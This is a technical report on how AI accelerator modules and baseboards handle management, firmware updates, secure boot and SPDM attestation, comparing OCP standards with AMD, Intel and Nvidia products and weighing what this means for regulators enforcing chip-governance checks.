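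Engineers can also use the Redfish interface to create errors on purpose, to test whether a data centre's software responds properly. The document defines commands that inject correctable and uncorrectable faults into memory or PCIe links. An owner with access to these commands could produce a convincing record of a failing chip, and might use it to explain why the chip was missing from the inventory. *OCP GPU & Accelerator RAS Requirements*, by Bhimanadhuni, Maddukuri and colleagues, gives fuller requirements for error handling.

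### From a draft to a test

Version 0.5 left much unspecified, including the file transfers needed for debug logs. DMTF standardised those transfers in August 2024. Work on Redfish has progressed further. The joint effort that Microsoft had announced became an OCP working group, which wrote a Redfish profile for UBBs. The profile is a file that software can use to check what a controller provides. The Open Compute Project's *Agenda and Minutes* show the GPU management profile at version 0.9.1 in July 2024 and version 1.0 up for review that October.

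DMTF's *OCP Summit 2025 Compute Module Aggregation* (2025) names a System GPU Management group at OCP as the place for further work. In *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu, who work at AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia, describe the profile on behalf of the working group. The profile covers 24 kinds of Redfish entry, including processors, sensors, certificates and software inventory, and sorts their contents into required, recommended and optional. They report that it was hard to agree on which properties belonged in each category.

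They also state that GPU baseboards contain a management controller, under another name, the "accelerator management controller", and cite OCP's HGX specification for it. This is firmer than the module specification, which leaves open where the controller sits.

A maker can run the Redfish Interoperability Validator, a test program, on its own board, and a cloud company can run it again when the board arrives. This is the closest thing in these documents to a common test for several makers' hardware, and both AMD and Nvidia support it. The validator can check that a controller returns a power reading in the right place and format, but it has no independent measurement to compare the reading with.

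### Merging the baseboard's data with the server's

A server with a UBB has two Redfish trees, one on the server BMC and one on the baseboard controller, but administrators would rather deal with one. DMTF advises server makers on how to combine them in *Redfish Aggregation Guidance for Compute Expansion Modules*. Engineers from Dell and Microsoft used a UBB with OAMs as their example at the October 2025 workshop.

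OpenBMC's *Redfish Aggregation* describes how the server BMC can collect entries from other controllers and present them alongside its own. The other controllers need no special support, and the only visible difference is a prefix in the web address of each collected entry. OpenBMC leaves the feature off by default, so an administrator may still have to query the baseboard controller separately.

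Aggregation would give an inspector one address per server and one format for everything in it. However, the inspector would be reading a copy that the server BMC controls. The server BMC also adds the prefix that marks an entry as coming from the baseboard, so the prefix is not evidence that the value came from an accelerator.

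## How is accelerator firmware updated, and how can a module prove what it runs?

A firmware version read through PLDM is only as reliable as the firmware that reports it. The standards address this with secure boot, which should stop a module from starting firmware that lacks an approved signature, and attestation, which lets a module prove to another computer which firmware it has started. Most governance checks for chips already in data centres would need both, because the checks would arrive as firmware updates and a regulator would later want proof that the chips were still running them.

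### A PLDM update, stage by stage

Device makers used to supply their own update tools, which ran inside the host's operating system. DMTF's *PLDM for Firmware Update Specification* defines a common set of messages to replace them. An "update agent", usually part of a management controller, supplies the firmware to the device. The Open Compute Project's r2.0 draft requires every OAM to accept PLDM updates over MCTP. It also requires the supplier to provide an in-band update program, so an owner can install firmware from the host without using the management controller.

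The update comes as a package, a file that contains one or more firmware images and a header. The header lists each image's version and size, and the types of device that can use it. For a PCIe device, the type might be a vendor ID and a device ID. One package therefore serves every module of the same model. A licence for one particular chip would have to carry the chip's serial number somewhere other than these fields.

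An update has six stages. The command codes below come from Xilinx's *PLDM IFWI Update*, which documents updates for one of AMD's accelerator cards.

1. **Inventory.** The agent asks what type of device it has found (QueryDeviceIdentifiers, 0x01) and what firmware the device holds (GetFirmwareParameters, 0x02).
2. **Request.** The agent sends RequestUpdate (0x10), and the device enters an update mode in which it refuses any other update. The agent then describes the images (PassComponentTable, 0x13) and names the one to install first (UpdateComponent, 0x14).
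3. **Transfer.** The device asks for the image piece by piece (RequestFirmwareData, 0x15), giving the position and length of each piece. It sends TransferComplete (0x16) when it has them all.
4. **Verification.** The device checks the image and reports the result (VerifyComplete, 0x17).
5. **Application.** The device writes the image to permanent storage (ApplyComplete, 0x18). If the package contains more images, the agent repeats the process for each.
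6. **Activation.** The agent sends ActivateFirmware (0x1A). Some devices switch to the new firmware immediately. Others need a reset, a reboot of the server or a complete power-off.

The device controls the transfer, verification and application stages, so the agent needs no special knowledge of each maker's chip. The agent can cancel an update at any time, but DMTF strongly advises against it. A partly updated device may not work properly, and the standard contains no procedure for repairing one.

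Activation often depends on the owner. New firmware can stay in storage, unused, until someone restarts the module or the server.

### Where the module checks the signature

The signature check belongs in the verification stage, but the DMTF standard leaves the method to the device's maker and does not define a signature format or specify who must sign. The package header has a checksum that catches accidental damage, but anyone who altered the file could calculate a new checksum to match.

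AMD's Alveo MA35D is a PCIe card, not an OAM, but its unusually detailed documentation shows one way to fill the gap. According to Xilinx, AMD signs each of the card's three firmware images when it builds them. A small controller on the card checks the signature with a stored public key before copying the image into place. The card keeps two copies of each image and replaces the backup only after the new version has started successfully.

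The same card has weaknesses that a regulator would have to look for in any product. Its controller has no write-once memory, so the public key sits in ordinary flash memory, and someone able to rewrite that memory could presumably substitute another key. AMD can't replace or revoke the key. The documentation says that each signed image includes a number meant to prevent the reuse of old firmware, but also that the controller does not check the version during a PLDM update and installs whatever the package contains. It does not explain how both can be true.

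Checking firmware only during an update is also not enough. DMTF allows devices that lack spare memory to write an image straight to its final location during the transfer, before verifying it. An attacker might also exploit a flaw in the running firmware to write to the flash memory, bypassing the update process. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot*, the OCP document that the OAM draft refers to for details, therefore advises against relying on update checks that only firmware performs. The module has to check its firmware again every time it starts.

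### Updates to a UBB go through Redfish

Blocker and colleagues route UBB updates through the baseboard controller's Redfish interface, but they do not prescribe how that controller should send the firmware to the modules. Because OAM r2.0 requires modules to support PLDM updates, the baseboard controller could act as the update agent for all eight modules. The server BMC would then have to send a large file only once, over a network connection much faster than SMBus. DMTF lets an agent update several devices at once, but modules on the same bus would share its capacity.

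Either controller could block an update or an attestation request. If the module checks the firmware's signature itself, it would reject any firmware that a controller had altered in transit.

### What OAM r2.0 requires

The Open Compute Project's draft covers security in about two pages. The strength of its wording varies between items, and sometimes within a single item.

| Subject | Wording | Content |
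|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | "Must" in the security section, "should" in the section on updates | The module starts only verified firmware |
| Root of trust | Required | Keys and start-up code in memory that nobody can change |
| Signature check at every start | Should | The start-up code checks the firmware before running it |
| Changes to the start-up code | Not permitted | Applies to production devices |
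| Protection against old firmware | Must | A security version number in unchangeable memory |
| Key revocation | Must | Covers the intermediate keys that sign firmware |
| Change of ownership | Should | Revoke the ownership key or replace the ownership certificate |
| Recovery | Must | Some way to restore damaged firmware |
| Two firmware copies | Should | One active copy and one earlier copy that worked |
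| Recovery over the sideband | Should | Used if both copies fail |
| Debug access from a remote location | Must be disabled | Physical access or an authorised token can restore it |
| Attestation | Recommended | Proof of the device's identity and firmware |

A module must support secure boot, but the OAM draft uses only "should" for the signature check that secure boot consists of. The intention is fairly clear, and Kelly's document uses "shall" for the same check. Still, a regulator relying on the draft alone would have trouble proving that a module without the check broke the rules. A cloud company can avoid this problem by writing Kelly's requirements into its purchase contract.

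#### Starting only signed firmware

The root of trust is the hardware, code and keys on which the other checks depend. In a chip it usually includes a small program in read-only memory (ROM) and some fuses, which the maker can burn once and never reset. Kelly describes a typical start-up as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker burns a hash of its public key into the fuses. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one.
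2. When the chip starts, the ROM program copies the first part of the firmware, with the public key supplied alongside it, from flash into memory inside the chip.
3. The program hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses.
4. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature. If they differ, it looks for firmware on the next storage device.
5. The verified firmware runs and checks the next part in the same way.

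The copying in the second step matters because flash memory is often a separate chip. An attacker with access to its wires could supply genuine firmware for the check, then different firmware for the processor to run. The OAM draft also says attackers should not be able to make this swap.

Kelly recommends an extra layer of keys. The key in the fuses signs only a list of other keys, called a key manifest, and the keys on that list sign the firmware. The maker can then keep the most important private key offline and use it rarely.

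#### Old firmware and leaked keys

Old firmware keeps its valid signature after someone finds a security flaw in it, so an attacker could install the old version and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, signed firmware carries a security version number, which the maker raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The module permanently records the new number as its minimum and then rejects any firmware with a lower one.

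The security version number is separate from the ordinary version number, which can go down as well as up. AMD (2025) describes a tool for its MI200 accelerators that can update the firmware or roll it back to a chosen version. Such a tool can work with rollback protection as long as the maker has not raised the security version number since the chosen version.

Revocation lets the maker cancel a signing key that has leaked. Kelly calculates that a single byte of write-once memory can cancel eight keys, one for each bit. The module must always keep one valid key, because without one it could not start any firmware. The maker therefore could not revoke the last key, even if it leaked.

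#### Recovery

If the active firmware fails its check, the module should try its second copy. If that also fails, the management controller should be able to send a working image over the sideband using the PLDM update commands. The draft says this image should also pass the normal start-up check, so recovery should not bypass the signature check.

The second copy could provide a way around an update, though, because it is by design an older version. Kelly permits separate rollback protection for recovery firmware and normal firmware, so a module might accept a recovery image that predates a governance check. The OAM draft also mentions an "authorized mechanism" for forcing a recovery, possibly the FW_RECOVERY# pin, but does not define it. Before relying on a firmware check, a regulator would need to know whether the update had replaced both copies.

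### How a module proves its identity and firmware

Secure boot protects the module, but a remote party cannot see whether it worked. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2023) defines the messages that provide this evidence. There is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

#### The keys inside the chip

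The proof depends on keys that the chip receives at the factory. OCP's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) describes a chain of these keys. Each device starts with its own secret random number, from which it derives an identity key pair. The maker's certificate authority signs a certificate for the public key. Palmer compares the identity key to a "trustworthy serial number". The identity key then certifies another key pair, the attestation key, which signs the device's reports.

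Ideally the device generates its own secret, which then never leaves the chip. Makers often prefer to generate secrets outside the device and load them in because this is faster on a production line. But someone at the factory might copy a secret and later use it to imitate the chip. Palmer recommends that devices generate their own secrets and requires the maker to report which method it used.

#### The exchange

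A verifier, usually a management controller, requests the proof:

1. **Settle the terms.** The verifier asks which SPDM versions and functions the device supports and chooses algorithms (GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS).
2. **Fetch the certificate chain.** GET_DIGESTS returns hashes of the certificates, so the verifier can skip any it has already checked. GET_CERTIFICATE returns the certificates themselves. The verifier follows the chain of signatures back to the maker's root certificate, which it must already have from a source it trusts.
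3. **Send a random challenge.** CHALLENGE contains a new random number.
4. **Check the signed reply.** The device signs a reply that depends on the random number. Anyone can copy a certificate, but only a device with the matching private key can produce this signature. A recording of an earlier reply fails because the number has changed.
5. **Request the measurements.** GET_MEASUREMENTS returns hashes of the device's firmware and security settings. The device can sign these too.
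6. **Compare them with reference values.** The verifier looks up the hashes of approved firmware. It can then accept the device, repair it, isolate it or disable it.

Each part of the firmware measures the next before handing over control, starting with the code that nobody can change. A device may combine several measurements in one register, using this rule:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

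The ‖ sign means the device joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. Later software can add to the register, but it cannot find an input that returns it to a chosen earlier value. Malicious firmware therefore cannot remove the measurement that an earlier stage made of it. This protection depends on the earliest code being trustworthy and on nobody being able to reset the register without resetting the device. Palmer requires that software alone be unable to perform such a reset.

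Palmer also requires the measurements to include anything that affects security, such as program code and debug settings. They must exclude settings that change often and don't affect security, since these would change the hashes needlessly. If someone turns on a debug function that could weaken the device, the measurements must reflect it. An owner with physical access might still be able to open the debug port, but an implementation that follows these rules would record the change in its evidence.

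#### Reference values come from the maker

A hash identifies a piece of firmware but contains no information about what the firmware does, so someone, normally the maker, has to supply a list of approved hashes. Nvidia supplies these for its networking products and calls them "Golden Measurements". The PLDM update package can now carry them too, in a reference-manifest field that came with version 1.3.0 of the update standard. DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0267* dates that version to December 2023, nine months after the OAM r2.0 draft. Chen, in *firmware_update*, added software support for the field.

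A cloud company mainly wants to know whether its chips run the maker's official firmware, so the maker's list is enough. A regulator might need to know whether that firmware contains a working location check. To find out, somebody would have to inspect the source code, build the firmware from it and confirm that the hash matched. Palmer also mentions a simpler policy, in which the verifier accepts a device on first contact and then checks for changes. This would not help a regulator if the owner had altered the firmware before that first contact.

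#### When the check takes place

Palmer describes a start-up sequence in which the server holds PERST#, the PCIe reset wire, active while it queries the device over the sideband, and releases it only if the responses are satisfactory. Devices should be able to report their attestation functions within 15 seconds of receiving power, even while the main data link is in reset. This sequence would let a server keep an unverified accelerator from working. However, the server's BMC would enforce the check, and the BMC's owner controls which devices it accepts.

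OpenBMC's *Redfish SPDM Attestation* proposes using a standard entry called ComponentIntegrity for attestation through Redfish, the route used on a UBB. An outside verifier would need to supply its own random number and receive the complete signed reply, because a "verified" status in Redfish would show only that a customer-owned controller had reported success.

### The OCP profiles

SPDM has many optional parts, so two products that support it may have few of those parts in common. A profile lists the parts that every product must implement. Blocker and colleagues included a draft profile for accelerators and expected the final text to appear in OCP's attestation document. Version 1.1 of that document, which Palmer edited, added a profile for devices in general in June 2023. OCP has since moved the document to GitHub.

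| | Blocker and colleagues' draft | Palmer's version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest SPDM version allowed | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Supplying certificates | Required | Required |
| Answering challenges | Required | Required |
| New measurements for each request | Required | Required |
| Signing the measurements | Required | Should |
| Signature algorithms listed | ECDSA with the P-521 curve | RSA, EdDSA, and ECDSA with the P-256 or P-384 curve |

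The draft requires the seven commands used in the exchange above and four more from SPDM 1.2. Two of the four, GET_CSR and SET_CERTIFICATE, let an owner issue its own certificate for a device and install it. The other two, CHUNK_SEND and CHUNK_GET, split messages that are too long to send at once. Palmer's profile includes the same four.

The two profiles agree on the main functions, and OpenPRoT, a project developing a root of trust, lists the same capabilities. But the two profiles differ on details that could cause problems. A chip that could sign only with P-521, the only curve in the draft, would share no signature algorithm with a verifier that implemented only Palmer's list. More seriously for governance, Palmer's "should" allows a device to report measurements without signing them.

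Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* lists the measurement capability of AMD's MA35D card as 01b, the code for unsigned measurements, whereas both OCP profiles specify 10b, the code for signed ones. It also does not list certificates or challenges among the card's capabilities. The card can report hashes for ten firmware components, which helps an administrator find a machine with outdated firmware, but a dishonest controller between the card and the verifier could replace those hashes without leaving a trace. "Supports SPDM" on a data sheet therefore does not establish that a chip can prove what firmware it runs.

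#### A common format for the evidence

Palmer's profile also requires devices to provide their evidence in one of two standard formats. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines one that suits accelerators, hard drives and other devices alike, so that a verifier does not need separate software for each maker. Every token must contain four items:

- the verifier's random number, which shows that the token is new
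- the device's debug status
- the number that identifies this profile
- the measurements

For each firmware component, the measurements should include the version, the security version number and a hash. A regulator could set a minimum security version number, such as 12, for the firmware on every licensed chip. If it trusted the maker to keep the required check in all later releases, it would not have to approve each one separately.

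Makers can add other values, including a device identifier, the time since the last start and up to five fields of their own. The device signs all of these, unlike the custom inventory fields in OAM r2.0. A maker could use one of its own fields to report a licence number or a count of operations without changing the format. The signature would prove that the module's firmware supplied the value, but the value would be only as reliable as that firmware.

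The profile requires one signature algorithm, ECDSA with P-384. OCP plans separate profiles for algorithms that resist attack by quantum computers. Chips with an older algorithm fixed in their hardware might not be able to support those profiles.

### Who can write the firmware

Any suitable controller can deliver a firmware package, but a properly designed module will start only firmware signed with an approved private key. A regulator with full access to a server's management network could read its sensors and request attestation, but would need the chip maker's cooperation, or a key the maker had delegated, to add a location check or a computing limit to the firmware.

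Accelerator makers currently sign the firmware. AMD signs the MA35D's firmware, and Nvidia offers customers signed PLDM packages for its Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems. The simplest arrangement for a governance check would be for a regulator to specify what the firmware must do and the maker to write and sign it.

The maker could technically delegate by adding another organisation's key to the key manifest that Kelly describes. But the keys on that list authorise firmware, which controls the whole chip, so a regulator with such a key, or anyone who stole it, could change far more than one location check. Chip makers and their foreign customers would have good reason to object.

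Kelly's rules on ownership require secure boot to allow a complete transfer of control, because cloud companies want control of the hardware they buy. Customer keys should replace the maker's keys. Manufacturers may not keep master keys, backdoor keys or keys in escrow, which would seem to rule out a hidden key for a government too. The owner of such a chip could write firmware that omits the governance check and sign it.

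Kelly also allows a design in which both the maker and the customer must sign the firmware and neither can override the other. This would suit governance better, because the owner could not remove a check, nor the maker add one, without the other's signature. The OAM draft does not settle the matter, since it states only that a module "should" support one of two ways to change the ownership credentials. Anyone planning a firmware check would have to find out, for each product, whose keys the chip accepts and whether the customer can replace them.

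Even when only the maker controls the keys, the owner usually controls the installation and can ignore an update, cancel it or put off the restart that would activate it. Removing the new firmware becomes much harder once it has started and the module has recorded a higher security version number, because the module will then reject the older version. A governance check would therefore be easiest to introduce before the maker ships the chip. For chips already in use, a regulator could require regular attestation and treat a missing or outdated reply as a breach of the licence.

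## How do AMD, Intel and other makers implement the standards?

AMD and Intel both build eight-module boards that administrators can manage through Redfish, but the designs differ considerably below that layer. AMD puts its own management computer on the board and ships firmware for nearly every chip there in one package. Intel publishes a long list of the values a Gaudi 3 module reports, but it leaves much of the board to the server maker and restricts access to its sideband specification. It is still unclear whether an AMD or Intel module can sign a statement about its own firmware, which most governance checks would need.

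### AMD's controller card

AMD calls its baseboard controller the Satellite Management Controller (SMC). On the MI300X and MI325X boards, it is a small card in its own slot, at the opposite end of the UBB from the server connectors. Patrick Kennedy took several of these machines apart in January 2025 for ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB*. A technician can undo a few screws and slide the card out. The chip under its heatsink is apparently an ASPEED AST2600. Server makers commonly use this chip for the server BMC, but here it manages only the UBB.

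A removable controller makes repairs easier, but any identity stored on the card would move with the card, not with the eight modules.

The SMC runs much the same software as a server BMC. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025), which covers flaws in the SMC, lists OpenBMC among the services behind the SMC's Redfish interface.

Server makers connect their own BMCs to the SMC in at least two ways. The BMC in MiTAC's MI350X server redirects Redfish requests to the SMC. MiTAC Computing's *G8825Z5_MI350X_BMC_v5.01* lists a fix for a bug in which the redirect dropped the query parameters, which narrow down what the sender wants. The bug shows that the server BMC can change a request on the way. Other server BMCs use PLDM. In November 2025, AMD fixed a fault that could make the SMC unreachable from these BMCs after the SMC's web server had been idle for five minutes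 (AMD, 2025). Here PLDM runs between the server BMC and the SMC, so the fix is not evidence that the modules use it.

AMD's engineers presented the MI300X board at the Hot Chips conference as a standard part. *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* (Smith and Alla, 2024) lists UBB 2.0 compatibility, Redfish for telemetry and logs, and servers from Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and Super Micro that accept the board. These servers range from 5U to 8U in height, so server makers can use the same board in different chassis.

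### One bundle for the whole board

An owner updates the board with a single bundle of firmware. Smith and Alla describe the method as Redfish with "PLDM bundles", which presumably means the owner uploads a PLDM package file to the SMC. AMD does not publicly explain how the SMC then passes each part to its destination.

AMD (2026) lists these parts in the May 2026 bundle for the MI350X and MI355X:

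| Part of the bundle | What it is | Changed since March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| ROT | Firmware for the root of trust | No |
| IFWI | The accelerator's main firmware image, in one version for each model | No |
| apcfg_active | Not explained; has fields for customer, security version and signing key | No |
| SMC | The baseboard controller's firmware | Yes |
| SMC FPGA and UBB FPGA | Reprogrammable logic for the controller and the board | No |
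| Retimer | Chips that restore PCIe signals as they cross the board | No |
| Remote management | Not explained | No |
| UBB VR | Voltage regulators on the board | No |
| OAM VR | Voltage regulators on the modules | Yes, for some suppliers' parts |

The MI300X bundle has nearly the same parts, but it lacks apcfg_active and groups all the voltage regulators under one heading. AMD (2026) lists 14 MI300X releases between July 2024 and May 2026, and the last changed only the SMC's firmware.

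The bundle is a convenient way to deliver a governance check. AMD could put one part of the check in the accelerator and another in the controller, then ship both in the same file, and owners already expect a new file every few months. Bundles reach owners late because server makers test them on their own machines first. For example, Supermicro was still validating the corrected firmware when it published its bulletin on the SMC.

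Attestation would be more complicated, because two boards with the same bundle can run different firmware on some of their smaller chips. The bundle contains five retimer versions and separate regulator firmware for different suppliers' parts, and in October 2025 AMD added support for "second source components", meaning substitutes from another supplier. If AMD's measurements cover those chips, a verifier's list of approved hashes will need an entry for every variant.

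AMD also seems to supply the bundles in two builds, an ordinary one and a debug one that lets engineers create faults deliberately. Since November 2025 it has listed two versions each of the MI355X's root of trust, SMC and remote management firmware. One of the two remote management files has "err_inj" (short for error injection) in its name, and a fix in the same release refers to a "production-debug" setting in which error injection can be active. Both remote management files have "signed" in their names, so a check that looked only for a valid AMD signature might accept either. A verifier would have to recognise the debug build from its measurements and decide whether to allow it.

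### Downgrades and signing keys

The MI350X blocks at least some attempts to install an older bundle. We know this from a bug in which the SMC blocked the downgrade without recording a Redfish event. AMD (2025) added a warning message in October 2025. AMD does not publish the rule for which downgrades fail.

The SecurityVersion field in the apcfg_active entry sounds like the rollback counter in OAM r2.0. It was 0 in both October 2025 and May 2026. If it is that counter, AMD had not raised it during that time, and the block on downgrades must depend on something else, such as the bundle's ordinary version number.

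An owner may also be able to bypass the SMC. AMD's rollback tool for the MI200, amdfwflash, runs on the host and handles both the main firmware image and the remote management firmware. In the July 2026 edition of the tool's guide, AMD (2026) lists the MI350 as supported, but not the MI300X. The MI350 has two target versions, the latest one and "ga" (the factory-installed version). The owner needs root access to the host and has to reboot afterwards.

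AMD does not explain why the controller refuses some downgrades while the host tool offers one. Perhaps the two rules cover different cases, or the chip itself would reject a factory image once AMD had raised the chip's minimum security version. A regulator should assume that an owner can remove a check added by an MI350 firmware update by downgrading, until AMD or a test on a real machine shows otherwise.

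The tool's guide requires all the accelerators in a server to have identical versions of both firmware images, and AMD does not support a mixture. This rule would help a regulator, because an owner who wanted to keep a new check off one module would probably have to keep it off all eight.

SigningKeyID, another field in the same entry, was 0 in October and November 2025 and 20 by March 2026. Something about the signing evidently changed, but the number alone does not show whether AMD replaced a key, revoked one or just started counting differently. The field also belongs to apcfg_active, so it may not apply to the accelerator's main firmware.

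### How the SMC reads a module

OAM r2.0 and Blocker and colleagues both call for PLDM on the sideband, but AMD's SMC very probably reads temperatures through AMD's own protocol.

The evidence is scattered through three years of release notes. In July 2024 AMD (2024) added "RMI registers" to the diagnostic file that the SMC collects. A year later AMD (2025) addressed stuck module sensors. The interface that the SMC normally used to read the chip's temperature occasionally failed, so AMD had the SMC switch to a secondary one. In May 2026 AMD corrected a false alert, "TSI and RMI interfaces have failed", that appeared when an MI300X lost power or reset.

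AMD's server processors have interfaces with the same names. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD SIDE BAND interface*, these processors have a two-wire management link over I2C or I3C, which AMD calls APML, that connects to a temperature sensor interface (SB-TSI) and a remote management interface (SB-RMI). On EPYC processors, AMD's BMC software reads temperatures through SB-TSI and uses SB-RMI to read power and set power limits.

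Both descriptions cover processors, not Instinct accelerators, so the link between the two is an inference, though a strong one because the names and functions match. TSI is therefore probably the normal interface for temperature, with RMI as the backup.

It is unknown whether the SMC also sends PLDM messages to the modules. It might use them for inventory or firmware updates and keep the older interfaces for quick readings. AMD has combined protocols like this before. Its *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* covers a family of PCIe cards that support both a private I2C protocol and PLDM over MCTP. The remote management firmware in the Instinct bundle could handle such messages on the module, but that is a guess from its name. Smith and Alla's phrase "PLDM bundles" does not show whether the SMC sends PLDM messages, because a file in PLDM format can be sent to the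 module over another protocol.

The question hardly matters to a company that manages its own servers, because the SMC translates the temperature and other readings into Redfish for the administrator. It matters a lot to anyone who wants to query the module without relying on the SMC. A tester who connected to the SMBus wires and sent a PLDM request for the temperature might get no answer, and would then need AMD's register descriptions to try to read it another way. AMD publishes the equivalent details for Alveo cards under an open licence, so publishing a specification for Instinct would not be a new kind of disclosure.

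The translation has had faults of its own, which AMD has corrected:

- Until July 2024, an idle MI300X's power reading through Redfish could differ from the in-band reading by around 100 watts.
- Until July 2025, some decoded error records always blamed module 0, whichever module had failed.
- Until October 2025, the MI350X could report different temperatures in-band and out-of-band for the regulators that supply its memory.

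All of this is normal for new hardware, but an inspector comparing two servers would need to know which bundle each was running before treating a difference as suspicious.

### Does each Instinct module support SPDM?

AMD says the MI300X platform supports SPDM. Smith and Alla list "SPDM attestation, measurement" under security for the whole eight-module board, but do not specify which chip on the board answers the requests.

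AMD's MI355X notes describe a problem in which "EROT certificates" appeared as "NOT VALID" in a Redfish query. AMD doesn't spell out the abbreviation, but Nvidia uses it for an external root of trust, a security chip separate from the processor it protects. The certificates were fine, but some servers started with a default date before the certificates became valid, so the controller marked them invalid. Setting the clock solved the problem. An outside verifier should therefore collect the certificates and check them against its own clock rather than rely on the controller's verdict.

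So the board has at least one root of trust, with certificates that software can reach through Redfish. It is unknown whether there is one for the whole board or one for each module. The bundle's single ROT entry fits either design, since eight identical chips could all run the same file.

A key on the baseboard could sign a statement about the SMC's firmware, and perhaps about measurements that the SMC had collected from the modules. It could not by itself prove which eight modules were present, and someone could move a module to another board without moving the key. With a key inside each module, a verifier could challenge each accelerator separately.

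Anyone with an MI300X or MI350X server could probably make progress on this by listing the certificates in Redfish and checking which components they name, and AMD could settle it with a short note in its documentation.

### Gaudi 3's wires and control logic

Intel's module for Gaudi 3 follows the OAM pin list closely. Supermicro's *Gaudi3 OAM Key Hardware* describes an SMBus port through which the BMC controls and monitors the module, and an I2C port that the module drives to communicate with other chips on or off the module. The module also has JTAG for debugging and a UART text console, and these four ports match management ports in the standard. It has a 16 MB flash chip, a tiny separate memory for inventory data, and temperature, voltage and current sensors on both the accelerator and the surrounding circuit board.

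Board management on the module is the job of a CPLD, a small chip whose logic the maker can reprogram. Intel's *HL-325 In-Band (IB) CPLD Programming* gives three ways to update it:

1. **JTAG from the BMC.** The BMC drives the programming wires itself. The server maker has to adapt a special utility to run on the BMC.
2. **Out-of-band PLDM.** The BMC sends the new image to the module over I2C, using PLDM's firmware-update messages. The module then programs the CPLD through its own internal JTAG connection.
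3. **The in-band tool.** An administrator runs Intel's hl-fw-loader program on the host. The image travels over PCIe, and the module again does the programming.

The PLDM route is the clearest public evidence that any OAM product accepts the update messages the standard calls for. This evidence concerns the CPLD, so it does not prove that Gaudi 3's main firmware can be updated the same way, though it would be odd to build the mechanism for only the smaller chip. Intel's Redfish model also has a field for the version of each module's PLDM descriptor records, so the module appears to support PLDM monitoring.

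Intel publishes step-by-step instructions only for the in-band tool. The administrator unloads the drivers, starts one update in each of eight terminal windows, and then switches the machine off and on again. Modules with very old control logic need an intermediate version first, because the update fails without it.

### Development and production keys

The choice of CPLD file depends on which key the chip holds, and Intel gives a table for matching them.

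| CPLD type | Module versions that use it | Key | Update file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15D_ES3 | Engineering samples | "RnD_KAK" | Its own file |
| 15D_HBN | Qualification samples and production modules | Key 0, "RnD_KAK" | Ordinary file |
| 15D_HBN | Qualification samples and production modules | Key 1, "Production_KAK0" | File marked "KAK0_ISK1_revoke_ISK0_signed" |

Intel does not explain the abbreviations. The last file name suggests a key hierarchy like the one Kelly recommends. The image seems to have been signed with ISK0 and to revoke ISK1.

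The same type of CPLD can hold either a development key or a production key, so an inspector could not tell which key it holds from the chip type. Intel provides a register to read and a version-checking file for its tool, but the tool may report incorrect information if the control logic is old. Companies usually guard development keys less strictly because more engineers need them. Anyone who obtained the development key could presumably sign new control logic for every module that still trusts it.

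The risk is limited, partly because these keys protect the CPLD and not the accelerator's main firmware, which has its own keys. The number of modules with development keys that have left Intel is unknown, but Intel would have little reason to publish update instructions for them if none had. A licence that relied on Gaudi 3's hardware could require production keys.

### What Gaudi 3 reports, and what Intel keeps back

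Intel's public Redfish model for Gaudi 3 is more detailed about firmware security than anything AMD publishes for Instinct. Intel lists the current security version number, the minimum the module will accept, the index of the public key in use, and five fields that show whether particular keys have been revoked. The model also includes alerts for a bad signature, firmware with too low a security version, and a revoked key. These fields and alerts closely fit OAM r2.0's rules on rollback and revocation.

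All of these are plain values. The model has no SPDM or ComponentIntegrity entry for attestation, so an outsider could not use it to verify the minimum security version that the controller reports. The module may still support SPDM under Intel's unpublished specification. Another field, "PermanentSecured", has the sample value "Not permanent", but Intel does not define the field. If it refers to secure boot, a regulator would want to know who can turn secure boot off.

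Two features of Intel's Gaudi 3 would make it harder to write a management tool that works across vendors. Intel arranges its PCIe entries differently from the OCP specification, which it says "requires correction". Software written strictly to the OCP layout would therefore need exceptions for Gaudi 3, even if Intel is right about the error. Several alert descriptions also contain only the words "To be filled by Intel".

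Responsibility for the Gaudi 3 baseboard is split between Intel and the server maker. The board, the HLB-325, has two CPLDs and a set of retimers. Intel's *Firmware Upgrade and Platform Level Components* refers owners to the server maker's documentation for updates to these parts and to the BMC. Supermicro's *Redfish 5.0* (2025), for example, has separate procedures for updating UBB control logic and UBB retimers. AMD's bundle covers all the equivalent parts. A regulator that wanted approved firmware on a whole board could therefore deal mainly with AMD for an AMD board, but would have to deal with Intel and each server maker for Gaudi 3.

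Intel's public pages do not mention a separate management processor on the HLB-325. The board's logic reports power faults and thermal alarms for all eight modules, and Intel refers throughout to "the BMC" as the computer that reaches them. The server BMC therefore probably manages the modules directly, without an intermediary like AMD's SMC. That would put one fewer computer between an inspector and the chip than in AMD's design, though the server BMC's firmware varies by server maker.

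Monitoring software does not have to deal with any of this. Intel's *BMC Exporter User Guide* describes a program that collects readings from Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 over Redfish and passes them to Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system.

Intel does not publish the Gaudi 3 OOB Management Specification, which should define the sideband messages. It keeps the specification and the board's BMC programming guide in two restricted stores, the "Intel Gaudi vault" and RDC. Intel's *Hardware and Network Requirements* directs readers to the same stores for the module and baseboard specifications. Customers without access have to contact their Intel support representative. A government could presumably get the documents by asking, or by making their disclosure a condition of an export licence, but an independent researcher could not check from public sources whether a proposed test would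 work.

### Nvidia's baseboard, for comparison

Nvidia's HGX board is managed similarly to AMD's, although HGX isn't an OAM product. Nvidia's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* shows one tray with the server's processors and BMC, and another with the GPUs, the switches that link them and a controller called the HMC. The owner can update firmware either out-of-band through Redfish or from the host. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* describes a separate update for the GPU tray, which uses a short file listing the Redfish entries to update.

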